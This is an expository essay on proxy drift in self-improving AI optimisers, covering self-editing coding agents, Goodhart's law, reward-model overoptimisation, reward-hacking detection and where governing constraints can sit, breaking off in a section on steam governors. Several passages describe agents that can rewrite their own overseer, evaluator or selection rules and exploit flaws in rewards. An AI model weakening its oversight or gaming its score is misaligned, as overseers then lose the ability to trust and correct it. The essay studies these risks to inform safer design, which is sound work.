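# Proxy drift in self-improving optimisers, and whether a governing constraint can be built in

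## The improvement loop, its proxy and the places a constraint can sit

A self-improving optimiser proposes a change to itself, checks the changed version against some measure, and keeps the change if the result is good enough. The changed system then proposes the next change. The idea dates from the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that machines able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". It stayed theoretical for decades, but working versions now exist, many built around large language models that write code. The literature on them is young. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, and 74% of them appeared in 2026, though its search favoured recent work.

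The measure in such a loop is usually a proxy for what its designers care about, and a system that keeps selecting for it can move away from what they wanted. This risk has led to interest in a governing constraint, meaning a rule or mechanism meant to keep the loop within set limits whatever else changes. Deciding where to put the constraint is hard because a later update may remove or weaken it if it is part of the optimiser, while a person or mechanism enforcing it from outside has to keep pace with a system that may be getting faster at changing itself.

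### One turn of the loop

A coding agent that rewrites its own tools is a simple example of an improvement loop. Such an agent is a language model wrapped in ordinary software, called the harness or scaffold, that lets it open files, run commands and edit programs. The harness includes the prompts, tools, memory and control code. Since the harness is code, an agent good enough to repair other people's programs can also edit its own harness. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) built such an agent, SICA, in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*. SICA's harness changes while its language model stays fixed.

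At the start of each turn, the agent reads an archive of its earlier versions and their results and looks for a weakness. SICA's first version, for example, could edit a file only by overwriting all of it, which was slow and wasteful. The agent then proposes and writes a remedy, in this case a tool that changes only part of a file. Next, the new version works through a test suite. In the main run, the suite held 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified (real faults in open-source Python projects), 50 from LiveCodeBench (competition-style programming puzzles) and two sets of exercises the researchers made, one on editing files and one on finding where a program defines a name. A timer cancels any attempt that reaches 300 seconds.

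The results go into a single number:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

The score runs from 0 to 1, the cost and time terms cannot fall below zero, and a time-out halves the total. The version with the best result so far proposes the next update. Weaker versions stay in the archive but do not become parents, so later versions do not inherit a bad update. Over 15 iterations, which cost about $7,000 in model fees, the share of SWE-bench problems solved rose from 17% to a best of 53%, with a fall to 27% just before the peak.

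*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle in general terms as diagnosis, proposal, evaluation and implementation. This is a proposal-and-correction loop, meaning any repeated cycle in which variants arise, are checked, and are then kept, repaired or rejected. The gate is the step that accepts or rejects a proposed update.

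A gate can admit versions that score lower than their parents. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that also edits its own harness but keeps a much wider archive. Each new version attempts 10 tasks and goes on to 50 more only if it can still edit code. Any version that runs and retains that ability enters the archive, whatever its score. A separate rule then picks parents, favouring high scores and versions with few offspring but giving every archived version some chance. Over 80 iterations, which took about two weeks, performance on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. Twice in the ancestry of the best agent, a version did worse than the one before it, and a gate that required improvement at every step would have discarded those versions.

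### What the score leaves out

The true objective is what the designers want the system to achieve, whether or not anyone can measure it. For a coding agent, it might be correct, secure software that other people can maintain, at a sensible price. The proxy is the measurable score that stands in for the true objective. SICA's formula is a proxy, and it can score a failure almost as highly as a success. An agent that gives up on a problem after ten seconds, having spent ten cents, earns about 0.49, while an agent that solves it in 290 seconds for $9 earns about 0.53. No customer would regard those results as nearly equal. Robeyns and colleagues had reason to penalise time and cost, since slow and expensive agents are a nuisance, but the loop selects agents only by their score.

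Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to lose its relation to the true objective when somebody optimises it. A self-improving system repeats this optimisation, starting each round from the winner of the last. Proxy drift is the widening gap between proxy and true objective over successive accepted updates. Whether and how fast the gap opens depends on the proxy's errors. The worry is common among people who build these systems. Zhang and colleagues warn that if benchmarks miss properties such as safety and robustness, the Darwin Gödel Machine's loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, raise the narrower concern that repeated optimisation against a fixed set of tests may produce agents adapted to those tests.

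The Darwin Gödel Machine's loop evidently found more than tricks for one test. The best agent from its SWE-bench run had never seen Polyglot, a separate benchmark in several programming languages, yet it scored 28.9% there against 14.2% for the starting agent. However, transfer between two coding benchmarks is weak evidence about anything that both leave out, and neither tests whether the software is secure or easy to maintain. In a later system, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) hid the test tasks from the agents entirely, but they cautioned in *Hyperagents* that this does not eliminate gaming of the score used during training.

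Ren and colleagues' system, ELITE, doesn't run candidate versions of its agent on downstream tasks during the improvement process. It improved its starting agent from 60.0% to 85.6% on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% in the same comparison. Removing task evaluation from the loop removes one fixed target for the agent to fit, but whatever signal replaces it for choosing between changes becomes the proxy and has its own gaps in what it measures.

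A proxy can also fail because the system rewrites it. The editable part is everything the system's own updates can change. In SICA, it covers the prompts, tools, helper agents and even the oversight code, but not the language model's weights. In the preprint *MetaRSI / RSI2*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a system that can revise its training data, harness and weights. They call the component that each improvement procedure may change its "write surface". They keep four things off every write surface: a sealed evaluator, held-out tasks, the rule for releasing a new version and the record of resources spent. They argue that otherwise a system could raise its score by editing the measurement.

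Sealing the evaluator stops this kind of tampering but does not prevent ordinary Goodhart effects, in which the scoring rule stays as the designers wrote it and the agent gets better at raising its score in ways they did not intend. Tan and colleagues seem to accept this, because their objective function also subtracts a penalty for any gap between the signal that guides the loop and the sealed measurement. Such a penalty works only as well as the sealed measurement tracks the true objective.

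### Three levels of change

How much trouble an update can cause depends on what it changes. Some loops improve only the system's outputs, as when it drafts, criticises and revises an answer. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) puts Self-Refine, a method by which a model revises its own drafts, in this group, together with AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms. Both improve the program being written and leave the agent unchanged.

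A loop that changes the system keeps its edits. Pu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. Reminding it to test one patch affects only that patch. If the agent writes an instruction to run the tests into its standing prompt and the gate accepts it, later versions inherit it, just as they would inherit a bad instruction that the gate accepted.

The most far-reaching loops change the improvement procedure itself. In another variant of Pu and colleagues' example, the agent revises the rule that selects which past attempts it learns from. In a third, it revises the method for revising such rules, replacing a direct adjustment based on failure counts with a search over several candidates. Pu and colleagues call a system "recursive" only if it revises this method and then uses the new one in later cycles.

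*Hyperagents* offers some of the clearer evidence that changing the improvement procedure can matter. Zhang and colleagues combined a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself, in a single editable program. They let this program improve itself on reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots, then transferred parts of it to a new task, grading Olympiad-level mathematics. After 50 rounds, systems given only the evolved meta agent gained 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Systems given both evolved agents gained 0.63, those given only the evolved task agent gained 0.10 (confidence interval 0 to 0.56), and those given neither gained nothing. Nearly all of the benefit came from the improvement procedure. The language model and the evaluation method stayed fixed throughout, and the researchers do not claim to have shown self-accelerating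 progress.

Other writers require about the same standard of evidence for such claims. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which deals with robots and similar machines, uses four levels of evidence and keeps the highest for a revised improver that does better at later learning under controlled conditions. It also matters what the revised procedure includes. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) mentions an improver that revises how strict its own admission gate is. Such a change might admit better proposals that the old gate would have refused, or it might make it easier for any later proposal to pass. The score alone would not show which had happened, so *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) treats the validity of the feedback as something to establish by experiment, especially where a loop can modify its own evaluator.

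Few published systems can change the criteria they are judged by. Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, which works against a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended self-improvement, in which the criteria can change too. They place nearly all of the 1,250 papers they reviewed in the bounded class, but note that they can see only what the large AI laboratories choose to publish.

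### Who runs a constraint, and who can change it

An internal constraint is part of the optimiser's own goals or gate, while an external constraint is operated by a party or mechanism outside the optimiser. This distinction does not settle whether the system can tamper with the constraint. The term "self-improvement" is just as loose. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any loop that runs without continuous human supervision, even if the loop relies on separate teacher models, critics or verifiers.

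Who operates a constraint and who can change it are separate questions. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) makes a related distinction for software in general, separating the level at which a decision sits, who takes it, and how anyone verifies it. A steam governor shows why the answers can differ. The engine operates the governor through its shaft, and the governor cuts the steam when the engine runs too fast, but nothing the engine does can redesign the governor or change its setting.

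| | The system's updates can change it | The system's updates cannot change it |
|---|---|---|
| **The system runs it** | The overseer model that Robeyns and colleagues included in SICA | The rule for choosing parents in the Darwin Gödel Machine; a steam governor |
| **An outside party or mechanism runs it** | A hypothetical review service, run by another company, that reads its pass mark from a file the agent can edit | The sandbox and time limits that researchers placed around the Darwin Gödel Machine |

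SICA's overseer is a language model that runs alongside the agent, checks its activity every 30 seconds by default, and can send it a message or cancel its work if it is stuck or has strayed from the task. This provides a check on any single run, but Robeyns and colleagues left the oversight code open to self-improvement along with everything else, so a later version could have a weaker overseer or none. The agent can also weaken the review service in the table, because it decides what counts as a pass, even though outsiders run the service faithfully.

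In the right-hand column, updates cannot change the constraint, though some of it still runs automatically inside the loop. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine selects parents automatically, but the agents it produces cannot edit the selection rule. This arrangement is partly for convenience and may not last. Zhang and colleagues write in *Hyperagents* that fixed selection and evaluation make experiments more stable and safer but limit how much of itself the system can modify. They list removing that limit as future work and report preliminary results in which agents modified the selection rule.

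### Goals, gate and outside

A designer can put a governing constraint in three places. It can go into the goals, as something the optimiser is supposed to aim for when it writes proposals. It can go into the gate, as a condition every proposal must meet whatever the optimiser's goals. As a modest example, the Darwin Gödel Machine does not archive versions that can no longer edit code. Or it can sit outside the system, with a person who approves releases or a sandbox that limits what any version can reach. Zhang and colleagues consider giving their agent written principles from the start. They say the challenge would be to give the system an incentive to retain them, and one option they suggest is an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest, which is more like a gate than a goal.

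A constraint holds only if the system still meets the limit after many updates, including when updates come faster or grow larger. The limit might be that no version sends data over the network, or that the proxy score never exceeds an independent check by more than a stated amount. A constraint that holds has to support three kinds of claim that Pu and colleagues distinguish, which concern a single revision, the successors that inherit it, and what happens once the improvement procedure itself has changed.

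The faster a system produces new versions, the less time there is to check each one. Eighty iterations in two weeks is about six new versions a day, and a diligent engineer could read the changes in each. At a hundred times that pace there would be nearly six hundred a day, and by the time the engineer found a fault, many later versions might already depend on it. Zhang and colleagues say in *Hyperagents* that self-modifying systems could come to evolve far more rapidly than humans can audit or interpret. Larger updates are also harder to check, because tests adequate for a new file-editing tool may cover little of an update that replaces the tools, memory and planning code together.

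## How a proxy comes apart from the goal over repeated updates

A loop can drift even when its gate works exactly as its designers intended, because the gate compares proxy scores, which don't capture the whole goal. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a proxy that overstates every candidate's value by the same amount still ranks the candidates correctly, so choosing the top scorer does no systematic harm. Harm becomes possible when the proxy overstates some candidates more than others, because selection then favours the overstated ones.

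### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the possible failures into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial, and notes that they often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the proxy P is the true value V plus an independent error N, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A candidate that scores 4 may be very good, very lucky or some of each. Since value and error vary equally, the best estimate splits the score evenly between them:

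E[V | P = 4] = 4 × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(N)) = 4 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 2

A candidate that scores 6 has an expected true value of 3. The shortfall has grown from 2 to 3, but the higher scorer is still the better choice, so this kind of noise wastes effort without turning progress into loss. The overstatement can add up in a loop. If ten updates each show a measured gain of 4 and the gains simply add, the designers will record a gain of 40 but should expect a true gain of about 20. Repeating each test would expose the part of the error due to chance, but not a lasting quirk that the test happens to reward. Manheim and Garrabrant regard some regressional loss as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

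Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the system into unusual conditions, where the proxy no longer relates to the true objective as it did in ordinary cases. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limit. A software team might correctly observe that, among programs people normally write, shorter ones are easier to maintain. An agent that selects hard for brevity would soon produce dense one-line programs that nobody can read.

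In causal Goodhart, acting on the system changes the relation between measure and goal. Someone who uses a map of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills may build so many in one place that they slow the wind. In the crudest version, someone changes only the measurement, as when a teacher raises grades without teaching more. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a 2026 case of this kind. A mutated prompt raised a "rationale alignment" score from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the expected vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at its task of finding defects.

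Adversarial Goodhart, unlike the other mechanisms, requires a second agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant give the possibly legendary example of British officials in colonial India who paid a reward for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. A self-improving optimiser could develop this problem if its proposals came from a system that had its own aims and could predict the gate's decisions.

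Most of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples involve a single act of selection or intervention. They mention evolutionary selection only in a footnote, as a case in which each generation's candidates come from the survivors of the last. A self-improving optimiser is in the same situation.

### Why more optimisation can make things worse

A system sometimes improves for a while and then gets worse even as its score keeps rising. The simple noise described above cannot explain this, but *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric explanation for systems that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. It represents a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, by how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Each policy is then a point in a space with many dimensions, and the possible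 policies together fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in that space, and a policy gets more reward the further it lies in that direction. The proxy and the true objective are therefore two directions with some angle between them.

Training that follows the steepest increase in the proxy usually starts inside the solid and moves straight in the proxy's direction. The true objective also rises if its direction is less than 90° from the proxy's. Eventually the path reaches a face of the solid, beyond which no policy exists, and must follow it in whatever direction still raises the proxy. That direction may lower the true objective. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the true objective becomes more likely to decline the longer optimisation continues.

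The same thing can happen on a walk. Suppose the proxy rewards each kilometre travelled east, while the true objective lies 60° north of east. Each kilometre walked due east then brings half a kilometre of real progress. Eventually the walker meets a wall that runs from north-west to south-east. Each kilometre walked south-east along the wall still gains 0.71 km to the east, so the score keeps rising. But this direction is 105° away from the true objective, so each kilometre loses 0.26 km of real progress.

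Karwowski and colleagues tested how often such reversals occur in small environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated worlds, with proxies at various angles to the true reward. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Most proxies, though imperfect, caused no decline, and declines were less common when the angle was small.

The geometry also gives a stopping rule. Suppose the designers think the angle between the proxy and the true objective is at most θ. A step at angle φ to the proxy could then lower the true objective only if φ and θ add up to more than 90°. The designers can apply this by measuring gains in the proxy. They should stop when the next step would raise it by less than sin θ times as much as an unobstructed step of the same length. For the walker, θ is 60° and sin θ is 0.87. Sliding along the wall gains only 0.71 times as much as an unobstructed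 step, so the walker should stop at the wall.

Stopping there is the right decision if the wall runs south-east. If it ran north-east, each kilometre of sliding would again gain 0.71 km to the east, but it would also make 0.97 km of real progress, which would be lost by stopping. The rule stops at both walls because it is designed for the worst true objective within the allowed angle. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, it prevented every decline but lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

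The rule also requires a value for θ, which designers often don't know. If they set it too low, they may get no protection. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the way the proxy was learned or from an expensive direct check of the true reward, such as expert judgement. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, doubt that anyone can locate the breaking point of a general-purpose AI system in advance, and conclude that such systems need a principled limit on optimisation. They think a severe reversal is plausibly the default under strong optimisation, because real errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions under which a proxy stays safe. Most runs in the small environments showed no reversal, which gives some reason to doubt that default, although those environments are much simpler than general-purpose AI. Uncertainty about the breaking point is a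 good reason for caution, but it isn't enough to determine where to set the limit.

### Overoptimisation in language models

The best-known measurements of this effect come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023). Asking people to judge every answer would take too long, so developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then optimise a language model against those predictions, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a fixed "gold" reward model. They treated its judgements as the true objective and used them as labels to train a proxy reward model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is generally much larger than the proxy, to reflect that human preferences are too complex for a finite network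 to capture fully.

Gao and colleagues optimised against the proxy in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by "best-of-n" sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score climbed at first and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. They plotted it against the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model's spread of answers has moved from the original model's. For reinforcement learning the curve has the form

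R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, α sets the early rate of gain and β governs how quickly the proxy's errors catch up. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks when d is about 2.7 and is back where it started when d is about 7.4. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same form fitted models trained directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the evidence for a rise and fall is better than the evidence for this particular formula.

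A common precaution is to penalise the model for moving too far from where it began. This could limit how far the model moved, but *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, a summary by the researchers themselves, reports that in their setting the penalty did not change how much gold reward the model achieved at a given KL distance. The summary also reports that reinforcement learning uses much more KL distance than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, which makes any fixed distance a poor safety limit across methods.

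Later work suggests that the true reward does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* draws on a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, which found that the true reward can also improve throughout, decline immediately, or decline and then recover. The pattern depends on how the proxy's errors line up with the answers that optimisation favours.

Other recent work asks how much optimisation a given quantity of human feedback can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the problem as choosing among many answers with independent, normally distributed values, using only a limited set of comparisons between pairs. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

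√min(log M, K)

More optimisation helps while K is below log M. Above log M, the comparisons can no longer separate good answers from merely high-scoring ones, and further optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the best gold score depends on the number of comparisons, M, used to train the proxy. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and three much smaller proxies, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M explained at least 94% of the variation in the best gold score in every setting. Plain log M did about as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact form remains somewhat uncertain, but the score grows slowly under either. A 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only about 40%.

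This suggests that a loop that keeps optimising against the same reward model would exhaust the information in the comparisons, and that ten times as many comparisons would add only 2.3 to the useful KL budget. The result depends on using a gold model in place of people, and Aouad and colleagues list a test with human preferences as future work.

### Noticing the decline and stopping

The proxy score alone doesn't show where the turning point is, so most proposals use a second signal. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a statistic designed to detect reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the reward, and stops training when the statistic indicates it. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the resulting models beat those trained with an ordinary reward model, including one trained with a KL penalty. GPT-4's judgments are also a proxy, though a different one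 from the reward used in training.

*EvalStop* (2026) evaluates the model on downstream tasks during training. If performance falls at several successive evaluations, the system ends the run and keeps the best version so far. Requiring several declines avoids stopping for a single bad result, but it means the run continues for a while after the peak. In simulation, the method wrongly stopped 1.5% of healthy runs. Those simulations used artificial training curves modelled on Gao and colleagues' results, so they are weak evidence about runs in which performance follows a different pattern. The method could end a run that would have recovered from a decline, and it would not detect a slow loss of something the evaluations omit.

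*Detect Goodhart and shut down*, an online essay, proposes that designers specify what they want in several overlapping ways, give the planner only some of the conditions, and test its plan on the others. The idea comes from the validation set, the data that machine-learning researchers keep out of training to check whether a model has learned anything general. If a machine is asked to have hot coffee on the desk in five minutes, the hidden conditions might be that water use stays normal and that the number of people in the house does not change. A plan that passes the visible conditions but fails the hidden ones has probably exploited a gap in the specification.

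The essay concedes that a planner aware of the hidden test would treat it as an obstacle to get around. It also warns designers against reworking the goal until a plan passes, which amounts to training on the validation set. A self-improving optimiser could do this by accident. If the gate uses the same hidden conditions to judge 80 successive versions, the surviving versions have been selected partly for passing those conditions, so passing becomes weaker evidence each time. One commenter objected that hidden checks will also block good but unexpected solutions. The essay's author replied that this should not happen if the checks contain only things people want, but such a list is difficult to write for any task more complicated than getting coffee.

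Predicting reward hacking would give more time to react than detecting it. *SimHack* (2026) used records of 325 reinforcement-learning runs on programming problems to build a simulator that forecasts when hacking will begin under a new training recipe. Its forecasts were more accurate than estimates from five real runs of the recipe. Training changes chosen using the simulator delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% in later runs and also improved task performance. Hacking began sooner when the model made more attempts at each problem, and arranging the problems from easy to hard made hacking worse. A model's initial tendency to hack was not enough to predict when hacking would begin, because the recipe and chance also mattered.

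Instead of stopping, designers can avoid relying on one proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains against a set of plausible proxies that all correlate sufficiently with the true reward. Designers must still judge how strong that correlation is, much as Karwowski and colleagues' rule requires a bound on the angle.

This need for outside information seems unavoidable. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compares several remedies for reward hacking and notes that each relies on some access to the true reward, or to whether the model is cheating, at some stage of training. The remedies differ in when they need this access and in the resources it takes. Penalising detected cheating allowed true performance to recover and continue improving. Removing examples of cheating before reinforcement learning began kept cheating close to zero throughout. The researchers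 had a true reward to consult in these experiments, but developers working on open-ended tasks usually do not.

### When every accepted update is a small loss

A loop can go wrong without any single update looking suspicious. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves this with an agent that has a set of tasks and a gate that tests each version of the agent under a time limit. The true score is the number of tasks the agent would complete correctly with no time limit. The timed score is the number it completes correctly within the limit. The gate measures the timed score perfectly and accepts any version that raises it.

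The starting version of the agent answers all six tasks correctly but always just too late, so its true score is 6 and its timed score is 0. The first update makes the agent fast on task 1 but causes it to fail task 6. The second makes it fast on task 2 but causes it to fail task 5, and the third makes it fast on task 3 but causes it to fail task 4.

| Accepted updates | Fast and correct | Slow and correct | Wrong | Timed score | True score |
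|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update turns one slow success into a fast success and another into a failure. The fast success adds one point to the score the gate measures. The failure doesn't lower the score, because a slow correct answer already scored zero under the time limit. After three updates, the agent has lost half its original ability, although the gate has recorded an improvement each time.

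In this example, the timed score rises from 0 to 3 while the true score falls from 6 to 3. The drift is visible only in these changes. Comparing the raw scores at the end would suggest that the proxy had become perfectly accurate, because the two are equal.

The loss in this example arises because the gate receives no information about what happens after the time limit. Nothing in the example is trying to deceive the gate, and even a proposer with no goals could produce the loss by chance. The agents are fixed programs, some of whose answers take longer than others. They do not consult the gate or adjust their behaviour to its decision, unlike the programs in Moser and colleagues' separate theorems on the limits of automatic gates.

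A coding agent could plausibly make this trade. Under SICA's 300-second limit, an agent that replaced a thorough but slow method with a quick one might solve some problems sooner but no longer solve others. There is no evidence that SICA did this. Moser and colleagues prove that a chain of harmful updates can pass a correct gate, but they don't show that a real proposer is likely to find one. The same gate would also accept an update that made task 1 faster and left the other five unchanged.

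A longer time limit reveals the loss. If the gate allows 60 seconds and the slow answers take 61, a check with a two-minute limit would score the four versions at 6, 5, 4 and 3, showing a decline from the first update. Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the short limit for everyday decisions and re-evaluating with a longer one from time to time. If the first longer check comes after the third update, the agent has already lost half its ability. Using the longer limit for every version would catch the first loss but lose the speed that justified the short limit.

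The longer check can also miss drift. The same construction works for any time limit above a small minimum, so a two-minute test could fail to detect the same decline in agents whose useful answers take three minutes. Moser and colleagues do not settle how quickly drift could grow if the proposer adapted to the schedule of longer checks.

### A model of wearing alignment

Moser and colleagues show that drift can happen, but not how fast it typically happens. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (Chojecki, 2025) offers a simple model of how fast it might proceed. The agent in this model generates attempts, scores them with an internal verifier and adjusts itself according to the scores. Progress means a rise in an external score from a battery of tests. This score represents the true objective in the model, although in practice it would be another proxy.

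The central quantity is an alignment coefficient, ρ, which describes how well the internal score points towards improvement in the external one. At 1 the average update points in exactly the right direction, and at 0 it has no tendency to help. When the agent takes a step of size η, its expected gain is approximately

ηρ|g|² − (η²L/2)(ρ²|g|² + σ²)

The vector g points in the direction in which the external score rises fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. L is a bound on how sharply the landscape curves, and σ² is the combined noise from generating and scoring attempts. The first term is the progress from moving in the right direction. The second is the loss from overshooting and noise. Because this loss grows with the square of the step size, large steps can lower the external score even when ρ is positive.

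Chojecki then supposes that ρ falls as the agent optimises against its internal score, at a rate proportional to how fast the agent's parameters change. When ρ is small, the model can no longer guarantee further gain once ρ drops below

ρ_crit ≈ ηLσ² / (2|g|²)

Larger steps therefore reduce alignment faster and raise the level of alignment the agent needs. This threshold also rises as improvement becomes harder, because a flatter landscape makes |g|² smaller.

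To illustrate the trade-off, let L and |g|² both equal 1 and the noise equal 4, so the threshold ρ_crit is twice the step size η. Alignment ρ starts at 0.9. Suppose each update of size 0.1 reduces it by 0.01 and each update of size 0.2 reduces it by 0.02. If we ignore the small ρ² term and the curvature equals its bound, the expected gain from an update is η(ρ − ρ_crit).

| | Step size 0.1 | Step size 0.2 |
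|---|---|---|
| Alignment lost per update | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Threshold for further gain | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Expected gain from the first update | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Updates until alignment reaches the threshold | 70 | 25 |
| Total expected gain by then | 2.5 | 1.3 |

After ten updates, the larger step has gained about 0.8, compared with 0.7 for the smaller one, so a team comparing them at that point would choose the larger. By the twenty-fifth update, the smaller step has moved ahead and the larger one has nothing left to gain. If the larger-step loop continued to fifty updates, it would lose 1.2 of the 1.3 it had gained.

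Smaller steps delay the point at which improvement ends but don't prevent it. In this example, even vanishingly small steps could not produce a total gain much above 4, because every unit of movement reduces the alignment. Chojecki proposes periodically refreshing or strengthening the internal score with new human data, a stronger teacher or a better verifier, which would bring ρ back towards 1. He also shows that averaging several judges with independent errors reduces scoring noise and so permits larger steps. Averaging would not remove an error that all the judges share.

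Chojecki assumes the decay law, which he labels as heuristic, and does not measure it. Harder optimisation against a flawed score plausibly makes the score less informative, but his argument does not establish the rate of decline or show that it is steady. *SimHack* found that the onset of hacking varies with the training recipe and with chance, which suggests that a single constant rate would be too simple. Chojecki's guarantee ends at the threshold, but a real system might keep improving for some time beyond it.

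Refreshing the score has some experimental support. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of training in which the reward model was updated along with the language model, again with a gold model as the true objective. Overoptimisation diminished from round to round as the reward models came closer to the gold model, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds. Starting each round from the original language model was the most robust approach, though it left less freedom to optimise. A self-improving optimiser instead starts each round from the version that previous rounds selected, including any errors they let through.

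## How a governor works and when it fails

Refreshing a worn-out score and stopping a run when performance falls both correct a system after it has gone off course. Engineers have studied this kind of correction since the nineteenth century, first in steam engines. Their theory relates how strong and prompt a correction is to how much error remains, and it identifies some disturbances that a simple regulator can't remove, however it is adjusted.

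### Watt's governor

A governor is a device that measures a machine's output and uses the error, the difference between that output and its target, to adjust the machine's input. The best-known example is the one James Watt adapted for steam engines in 1788 from a device millers used to control the gap between millstones. Early steam engines pumped water, and it mattered little if their speed varied, but engines that drove factory machinery had to run steadily even though the load changed whenever somebody started or stopped a machine.

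The engine turns a vertical spindle, and two heavy balls hang from its top on hinged arms. The faster the spindle turns, the further the balls swing outwards and upwards. Their arms move a collar along the spindle, and a lever connects the collar to the steam valve. When a factory machine stops, the engine has less to push against and speeds up. The balls rise, the valve narrows, less steam reaches the cylinder and the engine slows down. When the load increases, the balls sink and the valve opens.

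The balls move far enough to be useful. In an idealised governor with weightless arms, a 10% rise in speed, from 60 to 66 revolutions a minute, lifts them by about 4 cm, from about 25 cm below the pivot to about 21 cm.

However, the engine does not quite return to its old speed after a lasting change in load. A heavier load needs a wider valve opening, but the valve opens wider only when the balls hang lower, and they hang lower only when the engine runs more slowly. The engine therefore settles a little below its original speed, where the extra steam matches the extra load.

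### Maxwell's condition for stability

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell, in *On Governors* (1868), separated regulators that leave such an error from those that remove it. He called the first kind moderators. Let P be the driving power, R the resistance, V the normal speed and F the amount by which the regulator opposes each unit of excess speed. A machine with a moderator settles when

speed − V = (P − R) / F

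If the surplus driving power is 10 units and the moderator removes F = 5 units for each extra revolution a minute, the machine runs 2 revolutions a minute too fast. Doubling F halves the error, but no finite F eliminates it.

In what Maxwell called a true governor, excess speed sets a separate piece moving. This piece keeps increasing the resistance as long as the machine runs too fast, and reverses when it runs too slowly. The piece can come to rest only when the speed is exactly normal. Engineers now call this integral action, because the position of the piece reflects the error added up over time. Watt's device is a moderator by Maxwell's standard, according to the James Clerk Maxwell Foundation's *Governors and Feedback Control* (2015), though people ordinarily call both kinds governors.

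Integral action can make a machine oscillate. Maxwell described a governor by the engineer Fleeming Jenkin that had adjustable regulating power. As it was adjusted to regulate more and more rapidly, the governor eventually began a "dancing motion" and the main shaft jerked. Maxwell observed that inventors of such machines generally thought about the intended motion and overlooked these others.

He showed that a disturbance to the machine's speed is a sum of parts, each of which can grow steadily, shrink steadily, oscillate more and more widely or oscillate less and less. A good governor allows only the two kinds that shrink. For Jenkin's governor this requires

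(F/M + Y/B) × Y/B > G/B

M is the inertia of the machine and B that of the moving piece. F is how strongly excess speed drives the piece, G is the resistance the brake adds for each unit the piece moves, and Y is the viscous friction on the piece. If M, B and F all equal 1, the condition becomes Y(1 + Y) > G. With Y = 1, the machine is stable when G is 1.5 but not when G is 3. Raising Y to 1.5 makes it stable at G = 3, since 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75. Without friction, the machine is unstable at any brake power. Maxwell's remedy was to hang a weight attached to the moving piece in a viscous liquid.

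His analysis applies to small disturbances, and he could not complete it for more complicated machines. For one combination of two governors, which engineers had already built and used, he found two conditions necessary for stability but could not show that they were sufficient. His Cambridge colleague Edward Routh later supplied a more general solution, which won the Adams Prize in 1877.

### Gain and delay

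Maxwell's equations contain no explicit delay, although the brake takes time to move. For a system that changes in separate updates, a step-by-step model shows the effect of delay more directly:

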